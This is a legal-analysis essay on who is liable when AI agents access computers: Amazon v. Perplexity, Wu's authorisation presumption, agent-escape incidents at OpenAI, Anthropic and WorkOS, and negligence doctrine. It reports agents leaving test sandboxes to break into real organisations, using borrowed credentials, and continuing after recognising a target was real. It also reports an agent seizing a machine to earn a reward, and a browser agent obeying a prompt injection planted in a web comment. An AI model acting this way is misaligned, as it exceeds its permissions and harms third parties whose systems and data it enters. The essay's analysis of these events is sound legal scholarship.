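Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details without making Apple a visitor to the shop. The judges seemed doubtful at the June hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). But on 4 August they ruled for Perplexity on a closely related ground and lifted the injunction.

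A claim under the CFAA requires that the defendant accessed a computer and did so without authorisation. Lawyers nearly always argue about authorisation, but the panel addressed only access, which it took to mean gaining entry. Judge Milan Smith wrote that it is "the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers, with the help of the Assistant", as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's, so those activities did not by themselves amount to entry.

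Without overruling Power Ventures, the panel pointed out that the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had spent most of its analysis on authorisation. So the panel never decided whether Amazon's letter had ended anyone's permission. If Amazon could show that Perplexity itself enters the store, that letter might matter as much as Facebook's did.

The panel also thought that keeping the assistant out of the store would leave consumers with less choice and needlessly hold back a new technology, according to MediaPost. Civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law. The EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) supported Perplexity, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined it. The American Civil Liberties Union joined a separate brief, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's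 *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

Giving directions to someone inside a place is different from entering it, up to a point. A person who guides a friend round a shop by telephone has not entered the shop. The comparison is weaker if the friend's eyes are shut and the guide chose the shop.

Amazon made much the same objection when it asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case. If a user types only "order paper towels", Amazon argued, Perplexity's software picks the Amazon store, submits the stored password and clicks through the secured pages, so "the user never chose to visit the Amazon store". The example shows how little the user may have decided. Still, someone who has stored an Amazon password in a browser and asks it for paper towels can hardly be surprised if it goes to Amazon. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block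 Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused the request for a rehearing on 10 September.

### Developers with more control

The panel kept its ruling narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," it wrote, in a passage McCarthy quotes. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. It noted that Amazon could still regulate customers through its terms of service. Most importantly, it did not decide whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the assistant in a way that lets the company itself "gain entry to Amazon's servers".

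Many agents already work differently from Comet. ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, uses what OpenAI calls "its own virtual computer", so a shop receives requests from a computer that OpenAI provides rather than from the customer's laptop. The customer types the same request and gets the same paper towels, but under the panel's reasoning it would be easier to describe OpenAI as the one that accessed the shop's website. Shumaker, a US law firm, concludes that system architecture may be critical to liability.

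That result is awkward because a company could reduce its legal risk by moving some software onto customers' laptops while its own servers still chose every click. The software's location is easy to prove but has little to do with who made the decisions.

The panel did not say how much control would be enough either. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the line undefined and currently invisible, and compares the ruling with two older disputes. In the Cablevision case, a court held that the customers who pressed the record button on a remotely hosted video recorder, not the company that ran it, made the copies. But Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG's customers operated the software with continuing help from the company. After many years, courts still disagree about who acts when a customer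 uses a company's machine.

Amazon is now disputing the facts behind the ruling. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by data from its own servers. Since the ruling depended on how Comet communicates, different evidence about that could lead to a different result.

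The ruling might not persuade an Australian court. The panel reached the same conclusion under a Californian law that also covers people who cause access, but in Australia a substantial contribution to the access is enough to count as causing it. Whoever runs the servers that supply the instructions for moving around a site very likely contributes substantially, and the user who started the task might too. An Australian court could therefore find that both caused the access, and then consider what each intended and knew.

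### Wu's presumption of inherited authorisation

Wu thinks courts should ask whom the software was acting for and stop asking where it runs. If an agent is carrying out its user's instructions, a court would presume that the user's authorisation also covers the provider, the company that supplies the agent. A platform could rebut this presumption by showing that a particular access served the provider's own purposes.

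One argument for this, from the law of delegation, is that account holders have always been able to act through other people, so they should be able to act through software, within the limits of the task. Wu also argues that customers entitled to access a platform do not lose that right by choosing a tool the platform objects to. In Oracle v. Rimini Street (2018), a support company used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for customers who had licences to them, although Oracle's terms prohibited that method. The Ninth Circuit held that using a prohibited method did not violate California's computer access law if the taking itself was generally permitted.

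Amazon's technical block does not change Wu's view, because the block targeted the software and left the customer's password valid. Wu calls such a block a terms-of-service limit "dressed in code". This reading is reasonable, but it is not settled law, because the Supreme Court left open in Van Buren what counts as a gate.

Wu's remaining argument is that the CFAA is a criminal statute, so people should have fair warning that they are about to break it. Wu says that no party can see, at the moment of access, which machine the software runs from or whether the platform has objected to it. That is true of most shoppers, but Perplexity knew how it had built Comet and had received Amazon's letter, so the argument is stronger for users than for providers.

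The exception is meant to stop companies from using their customers' permission to justify collecting data for themselves. Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder dog food and, while logged in, the agent also copies two years of order history so that its provider can study Amazon's prices. Wu would treat the provider as a separate visitor for the price study, unable to rely on the user's permission. In Wu's view, the exception does not apply to Perplexity on the present record, because Chesney found that it sent data to its servers to carry out users' requests.

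The test is harder to apply when one action serves both the user and the provider. A provider may earn a commission on the dog food, or use the session to improve its product. Wu's main formulation is strict and removes the presumption when the provider's use of a session goes beyond what is instrumental to the user's immediate command. Wu also cites a much more forgiving rule from employment law, under which employees act outside the scope of their job only if what they do serves no purpose of the employer. Under that rule, a price study that also helped the customer find cheaper dog food might count as part of the errand. The strict version is better because a request for dog food does not suggest consent to market research.

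### The platforms' objections

In its request for a rehearing, Amazon complained that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". It made the same point more mildly in September, when it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. An Amazon spokesperson compared such assistants to food delivery apps, which should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to Constantin, Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods.

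Security is the platforms' best argument. A provider that holds the logins of millions of shoppers is an attractive target for attackers, and a fault in its agent could affect all those shoppers. The platform may have to deal with the fraud and the angry customers, though it never chose the provider. Under Wu's presumption, the platform could not use the CFAA to keep out a careless provider as long as the agent did what its users asked.

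Platforms would also have trouble proving that the exception applies, because they never see the user's instruction. Wu accepts this, but replies that the agent's requests reach the platform's servers and that the platform can obtain the rest through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. A platform may therefore have to sue before it knows whether it has a case.

In response to the security argument, Wu argues that platforms have other remedies, such as blocking automated traffic, closing accounts and suing for breach of contract. The record contains no evidence that Amazon closed the account of any customer who used Comet. Amazon also runs its own agent, "Buy for Me", which buys from other retailers' websites for Amazon customers, so it may not want every website to have the veto it claims for itself.

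Wu's argument is the stronger one for shopping, because the customer is entitled to be in the store, the harm is mostly commercial, and contract law can deal with it without making anyone a criminal. It is much less convincing when the user had no right to be there.

### Four prompts

A user with an Amazon account might ask an agent in their browser to "buy the coffee I ordered last month". The user has chosen the shop, the account and the product. To do the task, the agent has to log in and open the order history, and the user could do both by hand. The Ninth Circuit's ruling and Wu's presumption fit this prompt well, and both lead to the sensible conclusion that this is an ordinary purchase by a customer. If the agent orders ten bags instead of one, the extra bags call for a refund, but the mistake doesn't turn the agent's access to Amazon into a break-in.

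Suppose a journalist asks an agent how much the Australian government spent on a certain medicine last year, and the agent reaches a restricted file on a government server. The journalist has no account there and may never have heard of the website. The journalist could lend the agent only the permission everybody has, to read the published tables. In Amazon's case, the customers had permission to enter, and the dispute was over whether they could use it through Perplexity's assistant. The journalist never had permission to enter the restricted area, so the ruling offers little guidance here. Applying its wording anyway would mean that the journalist "accessed" the server by asking a question about government spending.

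Under Wu's approach, an agent running a user's errand has only the access the user would have, so the restricted file stays off limits. But a provider becomes responsible only if it was pursuing its own ends, and this agent was working for the journalist throughout, looking for the figure because the journalist had asked for it. Wu designed this exception for disloyal agents, so it doesn't cover a loyal agent that exceeds its user's access.

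Ordinary agency law deals better with excessive zeal. A human agent has authority for an act only if they reasonably believe that the principal wants it done, and hardly anyone who asks for a health statistic wants the agent to break in to get it. The agent doesn't need to break in either, since it can report that the figure is not public. The access therefore went beyond what the journalist delegated, even though it was for the journalist's benefit. This means the user isn't responsible, but it doesn't establish who is. An evaluation run like the Medicare one has no outside user at all.

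If the journalist had written "get it whatever it takes", the agent would have had no more permission to enter the server than before. But the words may show that the user wanted the agent to go further, and a person can be responsible for requesting an act they had no right to authorise. Nosal, for example, was guilty as an accomplice even though other people logged in.

The phrase "whatever it takes" proves little by itself. Most people who say it mean that they don't mind how long something takes, and someone typing it into a commercial product may assume that the product will refuse to do anything illegal. It could be much more incriminating if, for example, the journalist added that the government had not released the figure and that the agent should find a way in. In Britain, wanting to get into whichever computer holds the figure could then be enough, if the user also knew that the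 access would be unauthorised.

What users say during the task may be better evidence than the original prompt. Suppose the agent reports that the website has refused access to the file and asks whether to look for another way in. A user who answers yes knows about the refusal and can no longer claim to be surprised that the agent kept trying. Clicking a button marked "Continue?" would be much weaker evidence, because people click such buttons without thinking and the button doesn't mention the refusal.

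The instruction may also come from a third party. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, email or document, hoping an agent will treat it as an order. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated this by asking Comet to summarise a Reddit page where a comment contained hidden instructions. Comet followed them, fetched a login code from the user's email and posted it where an attacker could have read it.

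The user in that demonstration had asked for a summary. Comet could reach the email account because the user was logged in, but the user had not given it that access for a stranger's purposes. Under Kerr's view of borrowed passwords, the access was unauthorised, because anyone who uses an account without acting for its holder is trespassing. Wu's presumption should not protect the provider here, because it applies when an agent follows its user's directions, and this agent was following somebody else's. But Wu's exception covers only a provider that pursues its own objectives, so the proposal needs a further rule for tasks that serve neither the user nor the provider.

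A person who plants such an instruction in order to steal data is the obvious one to prosecute. The British offence fits well, since this person wants the access and knows that nobody has permitted it. American law may be less clear after the Amazon ruling, because an attacker could argue that, like Perplexity, they only sent instructions to an assistant on someone else's computer and never communicated with the email company's servers.

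That defence ought to fail. The panel held only that sending instructions is not access "by itself", and Perplexity was helping users do what they had asked for, whereas the attacker uses both the assistant and its unwitting user as tools, as the poisoner uses the nurse. But the panel's test depends on how the computers communicate, and the attacker and Perplexity are alike in that respect. A court would have to say more about control to distinguish them.

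The developer may still be responsible to the user even if the attacker is guilty. An agent that treats text on a web page as an instruction from its user has a defect that the user did not create and probably cannot detect. But a user would share some of the blame if they had read a clear warning about the defect and still left the agent logged in to a bank account while it browsed unfamiliar sites.

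### Steps the user could not foresee

The Ninth Circuit worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA might make users guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting Perplexity. The panel avoided this by holding that it is the user who accesses the store. Taken literally, that holding makes users the main actors rather than possible accomplices. In his comments on the case, Goldman asks what it means for users if Perplexity is not liable.

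Criminal law protects users fairly well. A shopper who asks for coffee does not intend the agent to open a stranger's order, so any access to that order is unintentional, whoever counts as having accessed it. Civil claims under the CFAA require a violation of the same statute, so they should fail for the same reason. A user who learns that the agent opens other people's orders and sends it back for more would be at greater legal risk, because they cannot claim that the access was unexpected.

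Customers who sent Muse to Amazon in September saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to, so from then on they knew that Amazon did not want the agent there. But their own accounts still worked, and even Power Ventures treated a breach of terms as not enough for a CFAA violation. Amazon could argue that its message directly withdrew their permission, as Facebook's letter did. The better reading is that Amazon objected to the agent's access and not to the customer's.

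Contract law protects users less, because a person can break a contract without meaning to. Amazon's conditions of use make customers responsible for all activities under their account or password, with no exception for an agent that misunderstands its instructions. A customer could therefore lose an account because of something they didn't request and couldn't have predicted. Amazon has little reason to sue people who are trying to buy things from it, but a business that sells access to confidential data may be more willing to sue a subscriber whose agent downloads the whole database.

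American rules on electronic payments can place considerable risk on the person who delegates. Under the federal Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone a bank card and permission to use it is generally liable for every transfer that person then makes, even beyond the agreed amount, until the consumer tells the bank to stop. It is uncertain whether an AI agent counts as such a person. The rule is harsh but understandable when the cardholder has picked a relative or colleague whose character they can judge. Someone who gives an AI agent a password usually knows the agent only from its advertising, while the company that built it has test results and records of what it did for other customers.

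## What the developer's configuration makes the developer responsible for

Those test results and records matter because rules about fault depend on what people knew, or should have known, when they made a decision. With an AI agent, people make most of the important decisions before the task begins. If the agent enters somebody else's computer, those decisions may be the only human conduct a court can examine.

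### Six choices before the task begins

Six parts of a configuration affect where an agent can go and whether anyone will notice:

- What training rewards. The developer decides this, and a company that rents the model usually has no way to check.
- Which safeguards are on. The developer builds them and controls who may run the model without them, though a deployer can add its own.
- Which tools and credentials the agent has. This is mainly the deployer's choice.
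- Whether the network is open. This is also up to the deployer, unless a contractor runs the computers.
- Who watches. Developer, deployer and contractor may each see part of what happens, so each can easily assume that somebody else is looking.
- Who can stop a run. The deployer can normally end a single run, and the developer can withdraw the model from everyone.

A developer testing its own model makes all six choices, unless it hires someone to help.

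Training is the hardest of the six to judge, because a developer can teach a model a bad habit without meaning to. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular time, through an interface that had no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI did not want a model that seizes control of machines, but it had rewarded the result without checking the method.

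### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during the ExploitGym hacking test, OpenAI's agents left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises allegations that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said they also accessed five customer datasets.

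OpenAI did not intend any of this. According to KQED, the company had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. It had also meant to limit their internet access to an internal service that fetched software for them.

OpenAI's position is more awkward because of what it knew. During training in May, agents that lacked a file or a link for their task looked for ways onto the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this at the end of the month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the internal service to move around OpenAI's network, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service offline, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted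 its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by the next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July problem did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. That is believable in a large company, but it is still bad internal communication, and the company is responsible for it.

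The choice of tasks also contributed. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent and then gave it tasks on which giving up may have been the best response.

### Anthropic and three organisations

After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so nobody had noticed them for about three months.

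In the exercises, the models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. The models reached a database containing several hundred rows of one organisation's live data. They also reached a security company's credentials and infrastructure, and a third company's application.

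According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection, but they could have found out. Anthropic lists checks that would have helped, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the runs. Someone could simply have tried to open a web page from inside the test environment.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mostly followed their instructions while misunderstanding where they were. This is a reasonable defence of the models, but it does little to excuse the company, whose staff run its operations. The defence is also incomplete, because in all four runs that affected the first organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion about its own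 target.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI can say that its researchers asked an innocent question. Anthropic cannot use its prompt to disclaim responsibility for the result here, because it asked for a break-in and gave the models false information about where it would happen.

### A researcher and WorkOS

WorkOS makes software that other companies' developers build on. An AI agent first entered one of WorkOS's internal sales tools on 25 October 2026 and copied records from it in bulk five days later. The records included business contacts, customers' account histories and excerpts from sales calls and support discussions.

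Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a security researcher came forward and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been running cybersecurity tests with ARTEX, an AI framework for finding weaknesses in computer systems, and told WorkOS that the agent had escaped from its sandbox. An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's records to WorkOS's logs. The match is good evidence that the agent was the researcher's, but the researcher is the only source for the escape and the lack of intent.

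At least two parties besides the researcher may have shaped the agent's behaviour: the developer of the underlying model and the makers of ARTEX. Their share can't be estimated, because nobody has publicly identified the model or explained how the agent got out. The researcher deployed the agent, so probably decided what it could connect to and whether anyone was watching it. The bulk copying came five days after the first access, which left enough time to check any logs.

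It would be hard to blame the makers of ARTEX just for making it. Criminals have used the framework, but WorkOS itself began testing its own systems with it on 3 November, four days after losing the records.

| Choice | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, from April | WorkOS, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Persistence and teamwork; some improper methods earned rewards | Safety training in place | Model not public |
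| Safeguards | Hacking filters off | Misuse filters and usual monitoring off | Not public |
| Tools and credentials | Shared credentials for an internal service | Tools for a hacking exercise | ARTEX |
| Network | Closed by design, with an indirect route out | Closed by design, open by mistake | Isolated, according to the researcher |
| Who noticed the intrusion first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, months later | A WorkOS employee, after five days |
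| Who could have stopped it | On-call staff, who let an earlier run continue | Anthropic and Irregular, neither watching live | The researcher |

OpenAI had by far the most warning. Anthropic's failure to check its statement about the internet looks like negligence, since there is no sign that anyone knew of the risk and took it anyway. It is too early to say whether the researcher was even negligent.

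### Reckless damage and intentional access

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company in OpenAI's position could be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and, by doing so, "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could say that OpenAI took a known risk when it told a very capable model to exploit software flaws, switched off safeguards and left the model an indirect connection to the internet.

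They find support in United States v. Morris. Morris did not want his self-spreading program to harm the computers it reached, and he tried to limit how often it copied itself. But he misjudged the rate, and machines at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed. The appeals court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage.

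In Bowen v. Porsche (2021), a similar civil case, a car owner sued over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage. A federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged the intent that the CFAA requires. The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it did not find that Porsche had broken the law.

Both cases are useful against a defendant who says that the program did more harm than expected, or that no human was directing it at the time. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars, so both intended the access and were mistaken about its effects. OpenAI says it never intended its agents to enter Hugging Face at all. In the clause, "recklessly" describes the damage, and the access still has to be intentional. On the natural reading of the text, recklessness about whether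 an agent will get out is not enough.

A prosecutor could not use the intention behind the test to supply the missing intent, because OpenAI wanted its agents to break into its own practice programs, which it was entitled to attack. Criminal law sometimes transfers an intention from one victim to another, so a person who shoots at one man and kills his neighbour is still guilty of murder, but the original intention must be a guilty one.

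An argument based on knowledge is more promising. If managers had let the tests continue when they were practically certain that agents would enter other companies' systems, a court might treat this as intention. The decision of 27 June comes closest to this, but the activity that the staff knew about was inside OpenAI's own network. When OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, it had just tried to close the route the agents had used. The repair was inadequate, but since OpenAI had attempted it, the company presumably didn't regard an escape as certain.

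The clause also covers only damage, which the CFAA defines as impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems. Reading a confidential file doesn't obviously impair either. A prosecutor could cite the changes that the agents made at Hugging Face as damage, but would have much less to cite in the Medicare case, where the only known change was a small test file.

Victims who sue under section 1030(g), which Cohen and colleagues also mention, face the same difficulty over intentional access.

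### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, before any of these incidents was public, President Donald Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security. According to Cohen and colleagues, section 4 directs the US Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. One example in the order is using agents to unlawfully obtain data that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

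Cohen and colleagues write that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". This seems overstated. An executive order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but it can't remove the word "intentionally" from a statute. The example also describes somebody who uses agents to get data for a bad purpose, which poorly fits a test that went wrong.

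They advise companies to record each decision to relax a safeguard, including the risks considered and who approved it. Such a record will make it easier for a company to deny that it was reckless. But if the record lists escape as a likely outcome and nobody acted on it, it will be at least as useful to prosecutors.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's claims against OpenAI do not depend on whether anyone intended the access. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

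California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is largely about configuration. Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out protections that it builds into public products, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He accuses the company of misleading the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. At a press conference, he rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

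OpenAI allegedly admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. These figures are hard to interpret because "lost control" might mean anything from a brief internal mishap to an attack on a hospital. Bonta says that OpenAI refused to give details of the full set. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company instead sent material that included "self-serving blog posts".

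Bonta also refers to attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information". If this means the Medicare portal, the description is misleading because nobody has reported evidence that the agent reached patient records.

The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, along with restitution, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if each misled customer counted as a separate violation. An order that let a judge supervise how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

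OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. His objection to being singled out has some force, since Anthropic's models also broke into real companies. But it doesn't help OpenAI on foreseeability, because it is difficult for any laboratory to call the problem a surprise if every laboratory has identified it.

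The case is at an early stage, and the allegations are untested. Bonta was still explaining it to the public in a newsletter on 22 November, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Reports since then have mentioned no ruling and no formal answer from OpenAI.

A smaller lawsuit does concern access. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the nonprofit alleges OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the nonprofit relies on a new state law that bars developers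 and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Wording that covers causing access fits a developer's conduct better than the CFAA's wording does. But the nonprofit still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, because preventing OpenAI from arguing that the AI acted alone doesn't show what the people at OpenAI knew.

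### Testing without the usual safeguards

Both laboratories say they switch safeguards off to measure what a model can really do. That is a good reason to remove the filters that block hacking, but not an instruction to stay within the test, which doesn't prevent the model from attacking the practice target. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also found that an automatic reviewer, which checks an agent's risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in each run it examined. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, after the event, but they suggest that it already had protections that would have done a good deal to prevent the attack without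 spoiling the test.

Anthropic accepts that testing a model without the public safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", so the more protections a developer removes, the more care it should take with the test environment.

The laboratories' reason, the need to measure hacking skill, is even weaker for the Medicare run. A question about medical spending does not appear to test dangerous abilities, so that need would not explain why OpenAI ran the model without its usual safeguards, though OpenAI may have had some other reason.

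### What a developer could foresee

Negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Developers can fairly say that nobody predicted hundreds of agents organising themselves to attack another company, which OpenAI calls the first known case of its kind, but that may not protect them from liability. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The explosion that burned him was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords still found the workmen's employer liable, because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child.

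Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, apply that principle to AI agents. They argue that because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published, deployers ought to know that this kind of harm can happen. A deployer therefore cannot use an agent's unpredictability as an excuse, because it is part of the risk the deployer could foresee. The researchers are also proposing a technical system to keep agents within legal limits, so they would benefit if deployers had a duty to use one. But their legal point is conventional, and it seems right, because a company that builds a sandbox has already foreseen that an agent might get out of it.

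The argument's strength depends on when people learned of each incident, which was not always when it happened. Anthropic's models entered real systems in April, but nobody was warned by this because the company did not discover it until July. Only OpenAI had access to its own warning signs in late May and June, and they make it hard for the company to say that it could not have foreseen an escape in July. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, every developer knew that agents could leave a test environment and break into another company. Anthropic's disclosure nine days later showed that a wrongly configured network was enough for this to happen, without an ingenious escape.

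By late October, the researcher with the ARTEX agent had access to all of this information. Two leading laboratories had publicly described how their tests, which were of the same general type, went wrong. An argument that might have worked in April was no longer very convincing by October. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its later incidents, since Asymmetric Security traced activity by OpenAI's agents on targeted websites as late as 20 September.

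The Medicare access happened in mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could not have learned from that attack. Its responsibility depends on what it knew from the May episodes, some of which resemble the Medicare access more closely than the attack does. On 13 May, an agent that needed a missing scientific file searched for it on Hugging Face using somebody else's credential. Like the Medicare agent, it was doing ordinary work, could not find what it needed, and used access that nobody had given it on an outside organisation's website.

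OpenAI reconstructed much of this history after July, so its staff may not have known about the borrowed credential when the Medicare run began. That would be a good defence against an accusation of recklessness but a weaker one against negligence, because the evidence was in the company's own records. Australian courts also set a low bar for foreseeability. In Wyong Shire Council v Shirt (1980), which Blycha and colleagues cite, the High Court treated a risk as foreseeable unless it was far-fetched or fanciful. By June, the risk that an OpenAI agent might go where it shouldn't in search of a file met that test.

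A foreseeable risk alone doesn't make a company negligent. A court would also ask how serious the harm might be and how much it would cost to prevent. For a question about published statistics, OpenAI could have limited the agent to reading ordinary web pages, or had a monitor stop it after repeated refusals. Neither sounds expensive, although a restriction that is easy to apply to one run may be harder to apply across billions.

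### The data holder's share of the fault

Every organisation in these cases had a weakness that the agent could use. Anthropic reports that its models needed only basic techniques, because the organisations had left flaws such as weak passwords in place. WorkOS admitted to four gaps, including a sales tool that anyone on the internet could reach and a predictable credential that should never have left a developer's computer. It accepted that proper controls would have reduced the harm or prevented the incident "entirely".

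Hugging Face is easier to excuse. Some of the flaws the agents used were previously unknown, and several of the exposed credentials belonged to its users. It also detected the intrusion and shut it down before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. The Medicare portal is harder to judge because Services Australia has confirmed a vulnerability but has not said how easily it could have found it.

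In criminal law, a victim's carelessness is no defence, so entering through an open window to steal is still burglary. In a civil claim for negligence, many courts can reduce the damages by the claimant's share of the fault, so WorkOS would probably lose part of any award against the researcher. It may also be liable to its customers, who trusted it with their records and had no say in how it protected them.

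An organisation's weak security does little to support a developer's claim that it could not have foreseen the access. Forgotten tools and poor passwords are common on the internet, and a company that tests hacking agents knows this better than most. It cannot reasonably assume that every organisation its agents reach will have perfect security.

Bonta argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' "unsafe experiments". That is fair but incomplete, because anyone who keeps other people's data online already has to protect it from criminals. A WorkOS customer whose sales calls ended up on a stranger's computer could reasonably blame both the researcher for letting the agent out and WorkOS for leaving the tool open.

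## Liability that does not depend on intent

A customer who sued over those sales calls would not have to prove that anybody meant to take them. Under much of civil law, companies are liable for harm they did not intend, so a developer cannot defeat such a claim just by showing that no human wanted the access. But civil claims usually require harm that a court can measure in money. Such harm would be hard to show in the Medicare case, because OpenAI found no sign that its agent had taken personal records or deleted anything.

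### Negligence without a loss

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused damage that the law compensates. Services Australia could make a fair case that OpenAI was careless, since the risk was foreseeable and the precautions seem easy to take, but it would find the duty and the damage harder to prove.

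The agency presumably spent money on its investigation. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, a loss that does not follow from personal injury or property damage. Courts are wary of such claims because one careless act can cost many people money. But the High Court of Australia allowed one in Perre v Apand (1999). Apand had supplied diseased seed potatoes to one farm, and nearby growers could then no longer sell their healthy potatoes in Western Australia. The court allowed the claim partly because Apand knew of the danger to the growers and they had no way to protect themselves.

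OpenAI would reply that Services Australia could have protected itself by fixing its website. It would also refuse to pay for the repair, since the flaw existed before the agent found it. The lost secrecy also has little value. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the information the agent took has since become public, which presumably means the statistics and not the program files.

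Hugging Face had a much stronger claim because it had to clean up dozens of affected servers, but it did not sue. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) explains that it instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Negligence law relies on victims to sue, and some victims need a good relationship with the defendant more than they need damages.

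### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In the traditional example, a person who keeps a tiger is liable if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, even if the cage was excellent. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI should be treated the same way. A claimant would then not need to work out what OpenAI should have done differently, which is hard to do from outside the company.

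An Australian court could not easily adopt this idea without legislation. Rylands v Fletcher (1868) established strict liability in English law for dangerous things that escape from land, but the High Court of Australia absorbed that rule into ordinary negligence in Burnie Port Authority v General Jones (1994).

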